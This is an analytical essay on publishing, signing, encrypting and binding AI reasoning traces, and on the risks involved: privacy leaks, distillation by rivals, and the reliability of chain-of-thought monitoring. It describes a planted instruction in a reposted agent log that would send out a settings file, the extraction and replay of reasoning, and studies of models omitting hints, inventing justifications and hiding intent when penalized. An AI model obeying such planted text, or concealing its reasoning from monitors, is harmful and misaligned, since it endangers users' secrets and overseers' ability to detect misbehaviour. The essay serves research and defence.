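In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning as readable text with a signature. Anthropic said at the time that the signature verified that Claude had generated a block of reasoning, and it required developers to return blocks complete and unmodified when the model was using tools. Signatures became much longer with Claude 4, when they began to include an encrypted copy of the reasoning. This suggests that the earlier signatures contained little more than a verification code, and that the server worked from the readable text.

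The arrangement had an exception: when Anthropic's safety systems flagged a block of reasoning as hazardous, the company encrypted some or all of it and left the other blocks readable.

Anthropic's 2025 design is a good precedent for signing reasoning without encrypting it, but a weaker precedent for preventing replay. The 2025 documentation doesn't describe any tie between a reasoning block and an account or conversation. Planted reasoning was also less dangerous then, because the server discarded earlier reasoning when the user sent a new message. Recent Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, so a planted block could influence a session for much longer. A provider that brought back the 2025 design would need to bind each block to an account or conversation.

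In the old design, the user and the model also had the advantage of reading the same text. With current Claude models, a user sees at most a summary written by another model, while the server gives Claude the decrypted original. Checking the summary for a planted instruction is less reliable than checking the text Claude will act on.

Developers of open-weight models mostly don't use signatures. DeepSeek's API accepts reasoning back as plain text. Alibaba's Qwen models have a setting that controls whether reasoning from earlier turns is kept. Panfilov and colleagues wrote the opening lines of Kimi K3's reasoning through a company that hosts the model, and K3 continued from there.

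Conversations evidently work without integrity protection. It would also achieve less for developers of open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can write whatever they like into its reasoning and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. A closed provider controls the only copy of its model and has more to defend. Someone who resumes a stranger's log is at risk with either kind of model, and with an open-weight model they have to rely on reading the log.

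### One log under four designs

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair the payment page of an online shop. The agent opens a settings file and writes in its trace, "The key is PAY-7731, use it for the test." The developer posts the log to show others how the repair went. An attacker copies the log, adds an instruction to send the settings file to an outside address, and reposts it. A stranger downloads one of the two versions and continues the session from another account.

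With the encrypted blocks of July 2026, the developer replaces PAY-7731 in the visible chat, searches again and finds nothing, but the copy in the block remains. The stranger can continue the work with all the agent's reasoning available, and could also extract the key. The hostile poster's order is in a genuine block from another session, where the stranger can't see it.

If the trace is plain and unsigned, the developer can find the second copy of the key with a search and replace it with X's. The stranger can then resume with everything except the key. For honest people this is the most convenient of the four designs. But a developer who doesn't search exposes the key to every visitor, and the hostile poster can type the order into the trace, where the stranger might not read far enough to notice it.

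Signing the plain text stops the hostile poster from typing into the trace, but it also stops the developer from cleaning it. Once the developer replaces anything with X's, the signature no longer matches, so the developer has to delete the whole block and the stranger loses the agent's reasoning from that step. A provider could offer to sign the cleaned version, but it would then be vouching for text its model did not write. The hostile poster can still get the model to produce the order in another session and copy the signed block across. The server would accept that block, although the stranger could see the order in it.

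Binding makes the server reject that copied block. The server also rejects the legitimate blocks, because the stranger's account did not create them. On Anthropic's models with preserved thinking, changing an early message invalidates every reasoning block after it, so even a developer who removed the key from the start of the chat would lose the agent's reasoning for the rest of the session.

Plain text has an advantage here over an encrypted block bound in the same way, which would give the stranger nothing. The stranger can paste the old plain-text trace into an ordinary message to show the agent which files it had checked and which tests had failed. An order hidden in the pasted text might still mislead the agent, like any other prompt injection, but the agent would receive it as material from the user, not as its own thinking.

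Under any design, the developer should cancel PAY-7731 as soon as someone notices the mistake, because nobody can take back a log that others have downloaded.

For users, then, much of the protection comes from binding, which doesn't require publication. Plain text adds the ability to inspect the reasoning. The table compares three designs with the encrypted blocks of July 2026, before the patches. "Bound" means tied to both the account and the conversation.

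| Failure | Plain, unsigned | Plain, signed and bound | Encrypted and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the provider's reasoning | Removed, because the provider gives it away | Removed, for the same reason | Reduced; customers can still try to extract their own traces |
| Secrets in a log whose owner checks the traces | Reduced | Reduced, but the owner must delete whole blocks | Reduced; strangers can't use the blocks |
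| Secrets in a log whose owner doesn't check | Worsened | Worsened | Reduced |
| Genuine block planted in another person's session | Reduced; readers can see it | Removed between unlinked accounts | Removed between unlinked accounts |
| Edited or invented reasoning | Worsened | Unchanged; the server still rejects it | Unchanged; the server still rejects it |
| Leaks through length or timing | Unchanged if the app hides traces, worsened if it shows them | Unchanged if the app hides traces, worsened if it shows them | Unchanged |

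## What would readers learn from the full reasoning?

Binding an encrypted block to an account stops strangers from using the block. Encryption also prevents the customer who made the request from reading the reasoning trace inside. Some parts of the trace could expose private data or help people do harm. Other parts would show outsiders how the model works and how accurately its provider describes it.

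### Harmful detail

Providers train models to keep harmful information out of their answers, but not necessarily out of their reasoning, because training the reasoning directly could make it less useful for monitoring. A model may therefore work through hazardous material and still give a harmless answer.

Panfilov and colleagues showed this with Claude Opus 4.8. They took a request about car theft from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and reworded it so that the model would reason about the subject at length but advise only manufacturers. The answer recommended better protection for cars, while the recovered trace discussed weaknesses that thieves exploit. This single example, which was partly about a well-known wave of thefts, shows that a trace can contain what the answer withholds. It doesn't measure how often a trace would help someone do serious damage.

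Anthropic faced the same problem when it displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) mentions child safety, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as subjects on which the reasoning might, in rare cases, be harmful. Anthropic encrypted such passages but still let Claude write them, since they could be important for reaching a harmless answer. For instance, a model that explains which household cleaners are unsafe to mix has to consider what the mixtures produce.

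Anthropic also warned that malicious users might learn from visible reasoning how to get around a model's safeguards.

### Private instructions and records

Developers already know the instructions and customer records that their programs send to a model, so they would learn little about these from the trace. The risk is that the trace reveals them to someone else, such as a user of the developer's app.

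*Leaky Thoughts* (Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how much private data reasoning traces contain. It tested 13 open-weight models, eight of them reasoning models, as personal assistants that hold a user's details and must decide which ones to share. The main test had 4,160 questions, covering 26 facts about each of 20 invented people in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. Each question asked for one fact, which the assistant should share in some situations and withhold in others. The researchers told the models to use placeholders in their reasoning, such as the word "age" instead of the number.

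Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder for private data in at most about 1% of their traces, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 5%. Real private data appeared in 19% to 78% of the traces, depending on the model.

The researchers labeled a sample of these leaks by hand and found that in about three-quarters of them, the model had simply recalled the fact. For example, a model that has to decide whether to reveal someone's age tends to write the age down before considering whether to reveal it.

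When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the answers protected private data about 10 percentage points more often, but the share of reasoning traces that used such data rose by about 12 points. A company that tested only its assistant's answers would see an improvement and miss the greater exposure in the traces.

Green and colleagues also tried replacing the private data in each trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. On average, the answers protected privacy about 3 points more often but included the facts they should have shared about 8 points less often. A provider could avoid this loss by replacing the data only in the copy it displays and letting the model work from the original, but users would then again be reading a different text from the one the model used.

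*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extended the research to confidential records about third parties. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, yet half of its replies exposed them in either the reasoning or the answer. The larger of two Gemma 4 models exposed records in only 3% of replies, so a high rate is not inevitable. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any model. Some models also translated German, French or Italian records into English as they reasoned, so a filter that searched for the original wording could miss them.

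These were constructed tests, and most of *Leaky Thoughts* used single questions, not complete tasks. It also tested only open-weight models, partly because closed providers hide the traces. But the secrets that Panfilov and colleagues found in public logs came from Claude and GPT models, so the behavior is not limited to open-weight models.

These results give the travel company a stronger reason to keep its booking assistant's traces from customers. Anyone can read the traces of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, but the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells developers not to show the traces to users without first filtering, moderating or summarizing them. OpenAI warns that the traces can contain invented content and language that does not meet its safety standards.

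### How well does encryption keep this material hidden?

One reply is that encryption protects this material poorly anyway, because a user may be able to get the model to reveal what it has read.

Models also disclose reasoning by accident. In tests by Green and colleagues, reasoning models wrote some of their reasoning into the answer 5.6% of the time on average, and the worst model did so 26.4% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the user's age while booking a restaurant table. It reasoned correctly that the restaurant didn't need this and refused. Then it started reasoning again in the answer, wrote that the user was 41, and refused a second time.

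Private facts were also easy to extract deliberately. In 24.7% of cases, a simple attack on the model's reasoning revealed at least one private fact that a similar attack on its instructions did not.

Those were open-weight models without the defenses that closed providers have since added. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal test, the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If these rates hold for each attempt, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per success instead of two. Outside attackers may do better than OpenAI's own testers, but the improvement is large.

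How much this helps depends on the material. A password needs to leak only once, so users still shouldn't rely on encryption to protect one. But someone who tries a few times to extract hazardous details would probably get nothing. Encryption is therefore a weak guarantee, but it still keeps material from most people, while plain-text release would make it available to everyone.

### What the summaries leave out

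Panfilov and colleagues compared reasoning summaries with recovered traces and found many summaries that misrepresented the reasoning, though they did not measure how common this was. A person who reads only a summary may therefore wrongly believe they know how the model reached its answer.

Their main example is a geometry problem about a pentagon from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. The summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning describes an orderly solution that starts from the law of cosines. In the recovered trace, the model first calls this a known AIME problem and states the correct answer, 60. It then tries to recall the solution, at one point attributing the problem to the 2019 contest, before it starts calculating.

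Anyone who uses the contest to measure mathematical ability needs to know whether the model solved a problem or remembered it. A reader of the summary would conclude that the model had solved this one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from the leading AI companies and several independent institutes, lists memorization among the testing flaws that traces can help uncover.

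Other summaries left out less, or differed from the trace in other ways. On another problem, both the summary and the trace began with the answer, 293, but the summary left out the model's remark that it was about to verify this by computing. On a third problem, Opus wrote a half-remembered figure with a question mark after it, then abandoned it. The summary stated that figure as fact, then gave the correct one two sentences later.

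A summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on a probability problem contained no mathematics. In the full trace, the model counted 1,920 favorable cases out of 10,395 and reduced the fraction to 128/693. The summary covered only the end of the trace, where the model considered how to present its answer.

Panfilov and colleagues could not check every word of the traces they recovered, so a provider could dispute any of these comparisons. If the provider published the original traces, anyone could check the comparisons against them.

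### Reasoning that is hard to follow

Some traces would puzzle readers. Panfilov and colleagues asked GPT-5 to reason privately about an obscure topic in chemistry and to answer only "Ready". The recovered trace starts "We need need comply" and continues in fragments with little of the usual grammar. A GPT-5.5 trace from a real programming session includes the line "Need maybe not need." A specialist in the topic could follow much of the first trace, and a programmer much of the second, but both would have to read slowly.

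The recovery method could have introduced this language, since a second model had to write the text out. That is less likely because the chemistry trace had as many tokens as OpenAI's API reported for the original, and other researchers had described similar language in OpenAI models in 2025. Panfilov and colleagues found that such language was widespread in GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and less common in Claude and Gemini.

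Publishing the reasoning as plain text would not make all of it understandable. Readers would still learn that some of it is hard to follow, which a fluent summary hides. A customer might reasonably trust an agent less after seeing that nobody could easily check its reasoning.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers training a second model to translate such reasoning into text that people can monitor. A translation can go wrong in the same ways as a summary, so readers would still need the original to check it.

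### Who would check the reasoning?

Providers already monitor their models' traces for misbehavior. Outsiders would add checks that a provider has little reason to make or to publicize.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, audited DeepSeek's models for censorship. The auditors gave DeepSeek-R1's readable reasoning for a question to DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, and treated V3's reply as the answer the reasoning should have led to. They flagged every case in which that reply differed in meaning from R1's actual answer. A difference could mean that R1 had left something from its reasoning out of its answer, or only that the two models write differently, so each case needs a closer look. The auditors could not have made this comparison if R1's reasoning had been encrypted.

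Customers may also notice problems that a provider's filter would miss, because they know what they asked for. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's payment page decides to skip a failing test. The shop's developer knows that this test prevents the page from charging shoppers twice, but a general filter doesn't have that information. O'Shei argues that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them in order to follow what an agent is doing. The trace is not always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and someone who reads it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage.

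Panfilov and colleagues cite Korbak and colleagues in support of oversight by a provider's many users, but the earlier paper is more cautious than this suggests. Korbak and colleagues say that visible reasoning would let users observe and report problems. They also warn that it "could backfire", and they neither recommend it nor advise against it.

Researchers can already do some of this work on open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss with readable traces partly so that researchers could study monitorability. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the data from OpenAI's own monitorability tests, along with code to calculate the scores. Outsiders can apply these tests to any model whose reasoning they can read, but for OpenAI's leading models they have to accept the scores the company reports.

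### Does the trace reflect the model's actual reasoning?

Even a complete, readable trace can mislead, because it may omit something that influenced the model's answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Some of the hints were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude mentioned hints of this kind 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. The traces that omitted hints were substantially longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

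In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. Claude learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test it mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of its traces. It often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

Newer results look better. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models in a similar way and found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases where it had influenced them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

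DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second, so much of the gap between 25% and 70% probably comes from the choice of hints and questions and from how the researchers judged the traces, rather than from changes in the models over the year. In *Lie to Me*, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0% by one judging method and 71.9% by another.

Hint tests may also make traces look less useful than they are, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing out any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks do require written reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the text the model writes, so a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the trace at some point.

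This argument applies best to harms that take long planning, such as a complex cyberattack. It applies less well to a quick biased judgment, for which a model may not need the trace. Even on a hard task, a trace could look innocent because it omits the incriminating part of the reasoning. Readers who find a plan to cheat have learned something important, but they can't conclude from an innocent-looking trace that the model behaved well.

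### Would published reasoning stay candid?

Korbak and colleagues fear that publishing traces would make them less informative over time. An offensive or alarming passage might embarrass the provider or create legal trouble, which would tempt the provider to train the model to write reasoning that looks safe. The model might then learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for "bad thoughts" could teach it to hide its intent while it continued to misbehave. A published trace from such a model would be reassuring but wrong, and the provider's own monitoring would suffer too because it relies on the same text.

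Not all training on traces has this aim. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains a model to be more open about what influenced it. The researchers add something to the prompt that may sway the answer, then use another language model as a judge. In one call, the judge sees only the answer and decides whether it went the way the addition pushed. In a separate call, it sees only the reasoning and decides whether it openly gives the addition as a reason for that choice. The two verdicts determine the reward:

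| Answer went the way the addition pushed | Reasoning openly gives the addition as a reason | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

The model loses points for hiding an influence on its answer, and for reporting one that the answer doesn't show. It earns the most when it follows the addition and discloses that it did. This scoring makes sense in an experiment about disclosure, but it would be a poor way to teach a model to resist bad influences. Public embarrassment would push a provider to train against disclosure, since an honest account of a bad motive would attract complaints.

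Models might also start hiding some of their reasoning without any such training. Anthropic raised this in 2025 as a much more speculative concern, suggesting that it might happen if models learned during training that their thoughts would be displayed. For now, models seem to have little ability to do this. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker reported for OpenAI that models had limited control over their reasoning text, and that this control was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at present. They added that training directly on traces could still make models harder to monitor.

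### Could a provider publish traces without training on them?

A provider could respond to these fears by publishing the traces and leaving them out of training. At least two companies have done so. Anthropic did not apply its usual character training to the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet displayed. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the traces of gpt-oss, though it knew anyone could read them.

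In 2024, OpenAI argued that it had to hide o1's reasoning because it couldn't train that reasoning to be presentable. With gpt-oss, it let developers see unpresentable reasoning and made them responsible for filtering it. The 2024 argument is therefore a stronger reason to hide raw reasoning from end users than from developers.

DeepSeek took a different course with R1, whose reasoning it publishes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that it scored the reasoning as well as the answer for harmlessness, to find and reduce risky, biased or harmful content. Korbak and colleagues fear this kind of training. For helpfulness, DeepSeek judged only the final part of the response, to interfere less with the reasoning. The paper does not attribute the decision to score the reasoning to publication, so it can't show that one caused the other.

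Hiding the traces doesn't guarantee that they stay out of training either. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had mistakenly shown the reasoning to some of the automated graders used to train its recent models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. ("CoT" is chain of thought and "RL" is reinforcement learning.) Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the reasoning was exposed for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

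OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that model's monitorability score. In further experiments, most of which exposed more samples than the real mistake had, the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI tested did not change substantially.

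Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that saw a draft of OpenAI's account, mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. As an example of what the tests could miss, the reviewer imagined a model that mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts. If the grader penalized only those mentions, the model could learn to stop making them, and its overall monitorability score would not change. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such warning signs at perhaps 3%.

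A provider that kept every grader away from the reasoning would still influence it indirectly, because the same model writes the reasoning and the answer. Training the answers to sound harmless can therefore change how the model reasons. Redwood Research calls this spillover and thinks it may matter more than the accidental grading. New models that learn from the outputs of older ones can also inherit their flaws. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause: rewards that do not match what the trainers want.

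All of these problems can arise whether or not a provider publishes the reasoning, but publication would greatly increase one indirect cause. Korbak and colleagues point out that people who see the reasoning may rate the answer differently because of it. If a provider trains on those ratings, it indirectly trains on the reasoning, even though its grader never reads a trace. For example, a customer might get a correct answer but give it a low rating because of a rude remark in the trace. Training on that rating would push the model slightly toward politer reasoning, and the effect could add up across millions of users.

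The provider could avoid this by collecting ratings only from people who saw the answer without the reasoning. It could also scan its training runs for exposed reasoning, as OpenAI now does automatically. Customers would have to trust it to do both, since a published trace doesn't show how the provider trained the model.

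## How much does full reasoning add to what a copier can already get?

Full reasoning helps customers catch a model's mistakes, but rivals can also train their own models on it. Rivals can already buy the model's answers and, usually, summaries of its reasoning. Publishing the full reasoning would give them better training material only if their models learn more from it than from those answers and summaries.

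To measure this, researchers can train copies of the same student on different material from the same teacher and then test them. If S is a copy's test score, then

added value = S(full traces and answers) − S(summaries and answers)

Both scores should come from the end of the copier's training, because a difference that later training would erase matters little. The copier may also be able to turn the summaries into more instructive text before training the student on them, which would raise the second score and reduce what the traces add.

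### Why a student learns more from a trace

A copier usually trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Suppose the teacher responded to a question x with the tokens w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ. Training lowers the student's loss:

L = −[log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote next, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. The closer these probabilities are to 1, the smaller the loss. The same formula applies whether the text is only an answer or a trace followed by an answer.

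In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, if the copier has only the answer, 21, the student must go from the question to the answer in one step. It might at first give 21 a probability of 2%. Training raises that probability, but the student may just memorize that 21 goes with these two numbers. That would not help it with 1071 and 595, whose greatest common divisor is 119.

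A trace breaks the jump into steps: 1071 − 2 · 462 = 147, then 462 − 3 · 147 = 21, then 147 = 7 · 21 with no remainder. The student might give these steps probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%, which multiply to 36%. (These percentages, like the 2%, are invented.) Each step is simple arithmetic that the student can nearly do already, and the same method works for 1071 and 595. The student also learns to write out steps before it answers, which gives it intermediate results to work from.

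However, a visible answer may already contain many of the steps. Anthropic's printed answer to this question does, so its trace would add little. By contrast, the agent that repaired the shop's payment page returned only a few changed lines of code, and its reasons for suspecting one file and ruling out another may appear only in the trace. Full traces should therefore add the most on tasks where the answer shows little of the work.

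### The first demonstrations

DeepSeek showed how much a small model can learn from a large one's reasoning when it released R1 in January 2025, along with several smaller models trained on R1's output. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested the smallest of these, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The model came close to R1 on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, scoring 81.4% against R1's 91.6%. It did much worse than R1 on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics (32.6% against 87.1%), and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (27.6% against 74.9%).

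Muennighoff and colleagues used far less material for *s1* (2025), training a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. The trained model became much better at competition mathematics. Outsiders could read the closed Gemini model's traces at the time, and releasing reasoning in plain text would let them do so again.

A weaker student may gain nothing from so few examples. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used another teacher to generate worked solutions to the s1 questions, then trained a student with half a billion parameters on them. The student scored 35.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, before the training and 35.0% after.

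DeepSeek's models and s1 show that traces are good training material, but not how much more a student model learns from them than from summaries. Measuring that would require training an otherwise identical student on summaries.

### Rebuilding a trace from its summary

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison and also trained a student on imitation traces. To make those traces, they summarized the traces of an open model whose reasoning anyone can read, then trained a second model to write the full trace from the question, summary and answer. The second model could then write a plausible trace for a closed model's summary and answer.

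The rebuilt trace only has to be a useful example of how to get from the question to the answer; it can differ from the hidden trace. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt traces for R1, whose original traces they could read. The rebuilt traces averaged about 5,000 tokens, against 6,100 for the originals. Their overlap with the originals was 53, on a scale where 100 would mean the same tokens in the same numbers. An off-the-shelf model with no training for this task produced only about 1,000 tokens, with an overlap of 35.

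The tests with R1 as the teacher give the best direct evidence because they include students trained on its real traces. The two students were the general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives their scores in percent.

| Student and test | No extra training | Summaries and answers | Rebuilt traces | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 71.2 | 63.0 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
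| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3 | 24.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 28.9 | 25.6 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama, LiveCodeBench | 13.1 | 11.7 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

Averaged over the six rows, full traces beat summaries by 9.0 points but beat rebuilt traces by only 3.4, so rebuilding closed nearly two-thirds of the gap. Results varied widely. For Llama, rebuilt traces did slightly better than the real ones on JEEBench, but the real ones led by more than 9 points on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues describe Qwen's 36.3% on JEEBench as matching the 43.7% from full traces, although it is 7.4 points lower.

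This test was also easier for the copier than a real attempt would be. The practice traces came from DeepSeek's open 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, so the rebuilding model learned from a close relative of the model it was meant to imitate. A copier working on Claude or GPT might have no such relative available.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a closed model, GPT-5.4 mini. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers themselves.

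Most of the 36-point difference comes from a drop in the score of the student trained on raw summaries, so it overstates what a copier gains from the rebuilt traces. Llama scored 42.1% before any of this training. The rebuilt traces raised its score by about 10 points, and the raw summaries lowered it by about 26. Qwen fell even further when trained on the raw summaries, from 71.2% to 19.8%.

The style of the summaries may be part of the reason. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini's summary of a vector problem contains a list of planned steps and a promise to be clear, but none of the actual working. A student that imitates this learns to announce a solution without working it out. Training on answers alone did similar damage to Llama, though much less to Qwen.

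Llama also did better when trained on R1's openly available traces, scoring 59.6%, 7 points more than when it was trained to copy the closed model, GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini and R1 are about equally good at MATH500, so a copier had little to gain from the closed model. Zhang and colleagues expect rebuilding to be most useful when the teacher is much stronger than any model whose reasoning is openly available. The experiment did not test that case, which is also the one that worries providers most.

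Qwen did better with more rebuilt traces, scoring 67.0% on MATH500 with those from 5,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini and 80.8% with those from 15,000. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training. A copier who can't get full traces may therefore make up some of the difference by using more rebuilt ones.

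### What happens after reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested their student models immediately after distillation. A serious copier would probably then train the model further with reinforcement learning, and Javaheri and colleagues argue that this changes how much the original traces matter.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the student sometimes finds. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

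pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, 128 attempts have a 1.3% chance of producing at least one success, so reinforcement learning will almost never have anything to reward. If each attempt has a 1% chance, that rises to 72%. Distillation only needs to make success occasional, and reinforcement learning can then make it reliable. An approximate trace may be enough for the distillation step.

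Javaheri and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why distillation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Distillation's next-token loss heavily penalizes a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher writes, so the student spreads its probability widely, covering more of the teacher's solutions but also some mistakes. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on answers that earned a reward. In their tests, distillation usually gave lower accuracy than reinforcement learning but raised the chance of success over many attempts. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy.

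The teacher in the main experiment was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that had been through reinforcement learning. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, with 3 billion. Another small model, with no special training, expanded summaries of the teacher's reasoning into full-length solutions. One copy of the student trained on these rebuilt traces and another on the original traces, and both then went through the same reinforcement learning.

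The table shows the results in percent. "Harder tests" is the average of MATH500 and Minerva Math, which is of similar difficulty.

| Stage | Harder tests, full traces | Harder tests, rebuilt traces | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, rebuilt traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | 13.1 | 10.4 | 33.4 | 24.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 21.8 | 48.7 | 36.7 |
| After a second round of both | 24.3 | 22.1 | 48.4 | 49.0 |

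After distillation, students trained on original and rebuilt traces scored 2.7 points apart on the harder tests, but the gap disappeared after reinforcement learning. Both finished more than 5 points above a student that had only reinforcement learning, which scored 16.1%.

The result is less clear on the other test and after further training. On GSM8K, the student with rebuilt traces was still 12 points behind the student with full traces after the first round, and below the 40.7% that reinforcement learning reached alone. It caught up in the second round, but by then the student with full traces had moved 2 points ahead on the harder tests. Javaheri and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on the harder problems, because a copier would want a stronger teacher's help with those. That is reasonable, but the second round suggests that the full traces may contain something the rebuilt ones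 lack.

Two further tests show that the student gained a lasting benefit only when the expanding model wrote out the steps missing from the teacher's summaries. When that model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, its text gave no lasting benefit, so the useful information must have come from the teacher. When the student trained directly on the summaries, its score rose at first, but after reinforcement learning it was no better than a student that had skipped distillation.

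Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with three closed models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For comparison, they recovered full traces from the Claude and GPT models using a version of the replay attack that still worked on one cloud service. More than 99% of the recovered traces matched the lengths that the providers reported. After reinforcement learning, the student again performed similarly with rebuilt and full traces. Patches had stopped the attack on Gemini, so there were no full Gemini traces to compare.

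On the harder tests, the 3-billion-parameter student averaged 19.6% when trained on full traces from GPT-5 mini and 20.7% on those from Claude, both closed models, compared with 21.5% on traces from the open 14-billion-parameter teacher. The student apparently gained nothing from a more advanced teacher, so testing it is a poor way to measure how useful such a teacher's traces are. Full traces might matter more to a much larger student if it could use details that this one could not.

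The finding also depends heavily on one student model. When Javaheri and colleagues tried Qwen2.5 models, the scores after reinforcement learning were the same whether the student had trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or neither. Two other small models performed too poorly for the test to work.

All the tasks were mathematical, and the traces were short. Half of the Claude traces had 175 tokens or fewer. One problem was to count the orders in which someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas. GPT-5 mini's summary gives the formula, the arithmetic and a second method that also leads to 210, so a copier would have very little left to rebuild.

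### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI tested longer and more sensitive work. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) has a section on why exact traces need protection in cybersecurity. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the scores.

The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, from OpenAI's most capable line, working on programming and defensive security. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the reasoning summaries that users can see, the other on the full traces, and both then had a light course of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components, and on a second cybersecurity test, SEC-bench Pro. With the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens on OpenAI's weighted count, the scores in percent were:

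| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap on one test and widened it on the other. Full traces still added 8 to 10 points at the end, more than Javaheri and colleagues found on any of their harder tests.

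The advantage depended on how long the students were allowed to reason. When OpenAI limited them to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, the order on ExploitBench reversed. The student trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at length may do badly if it has to stop early.

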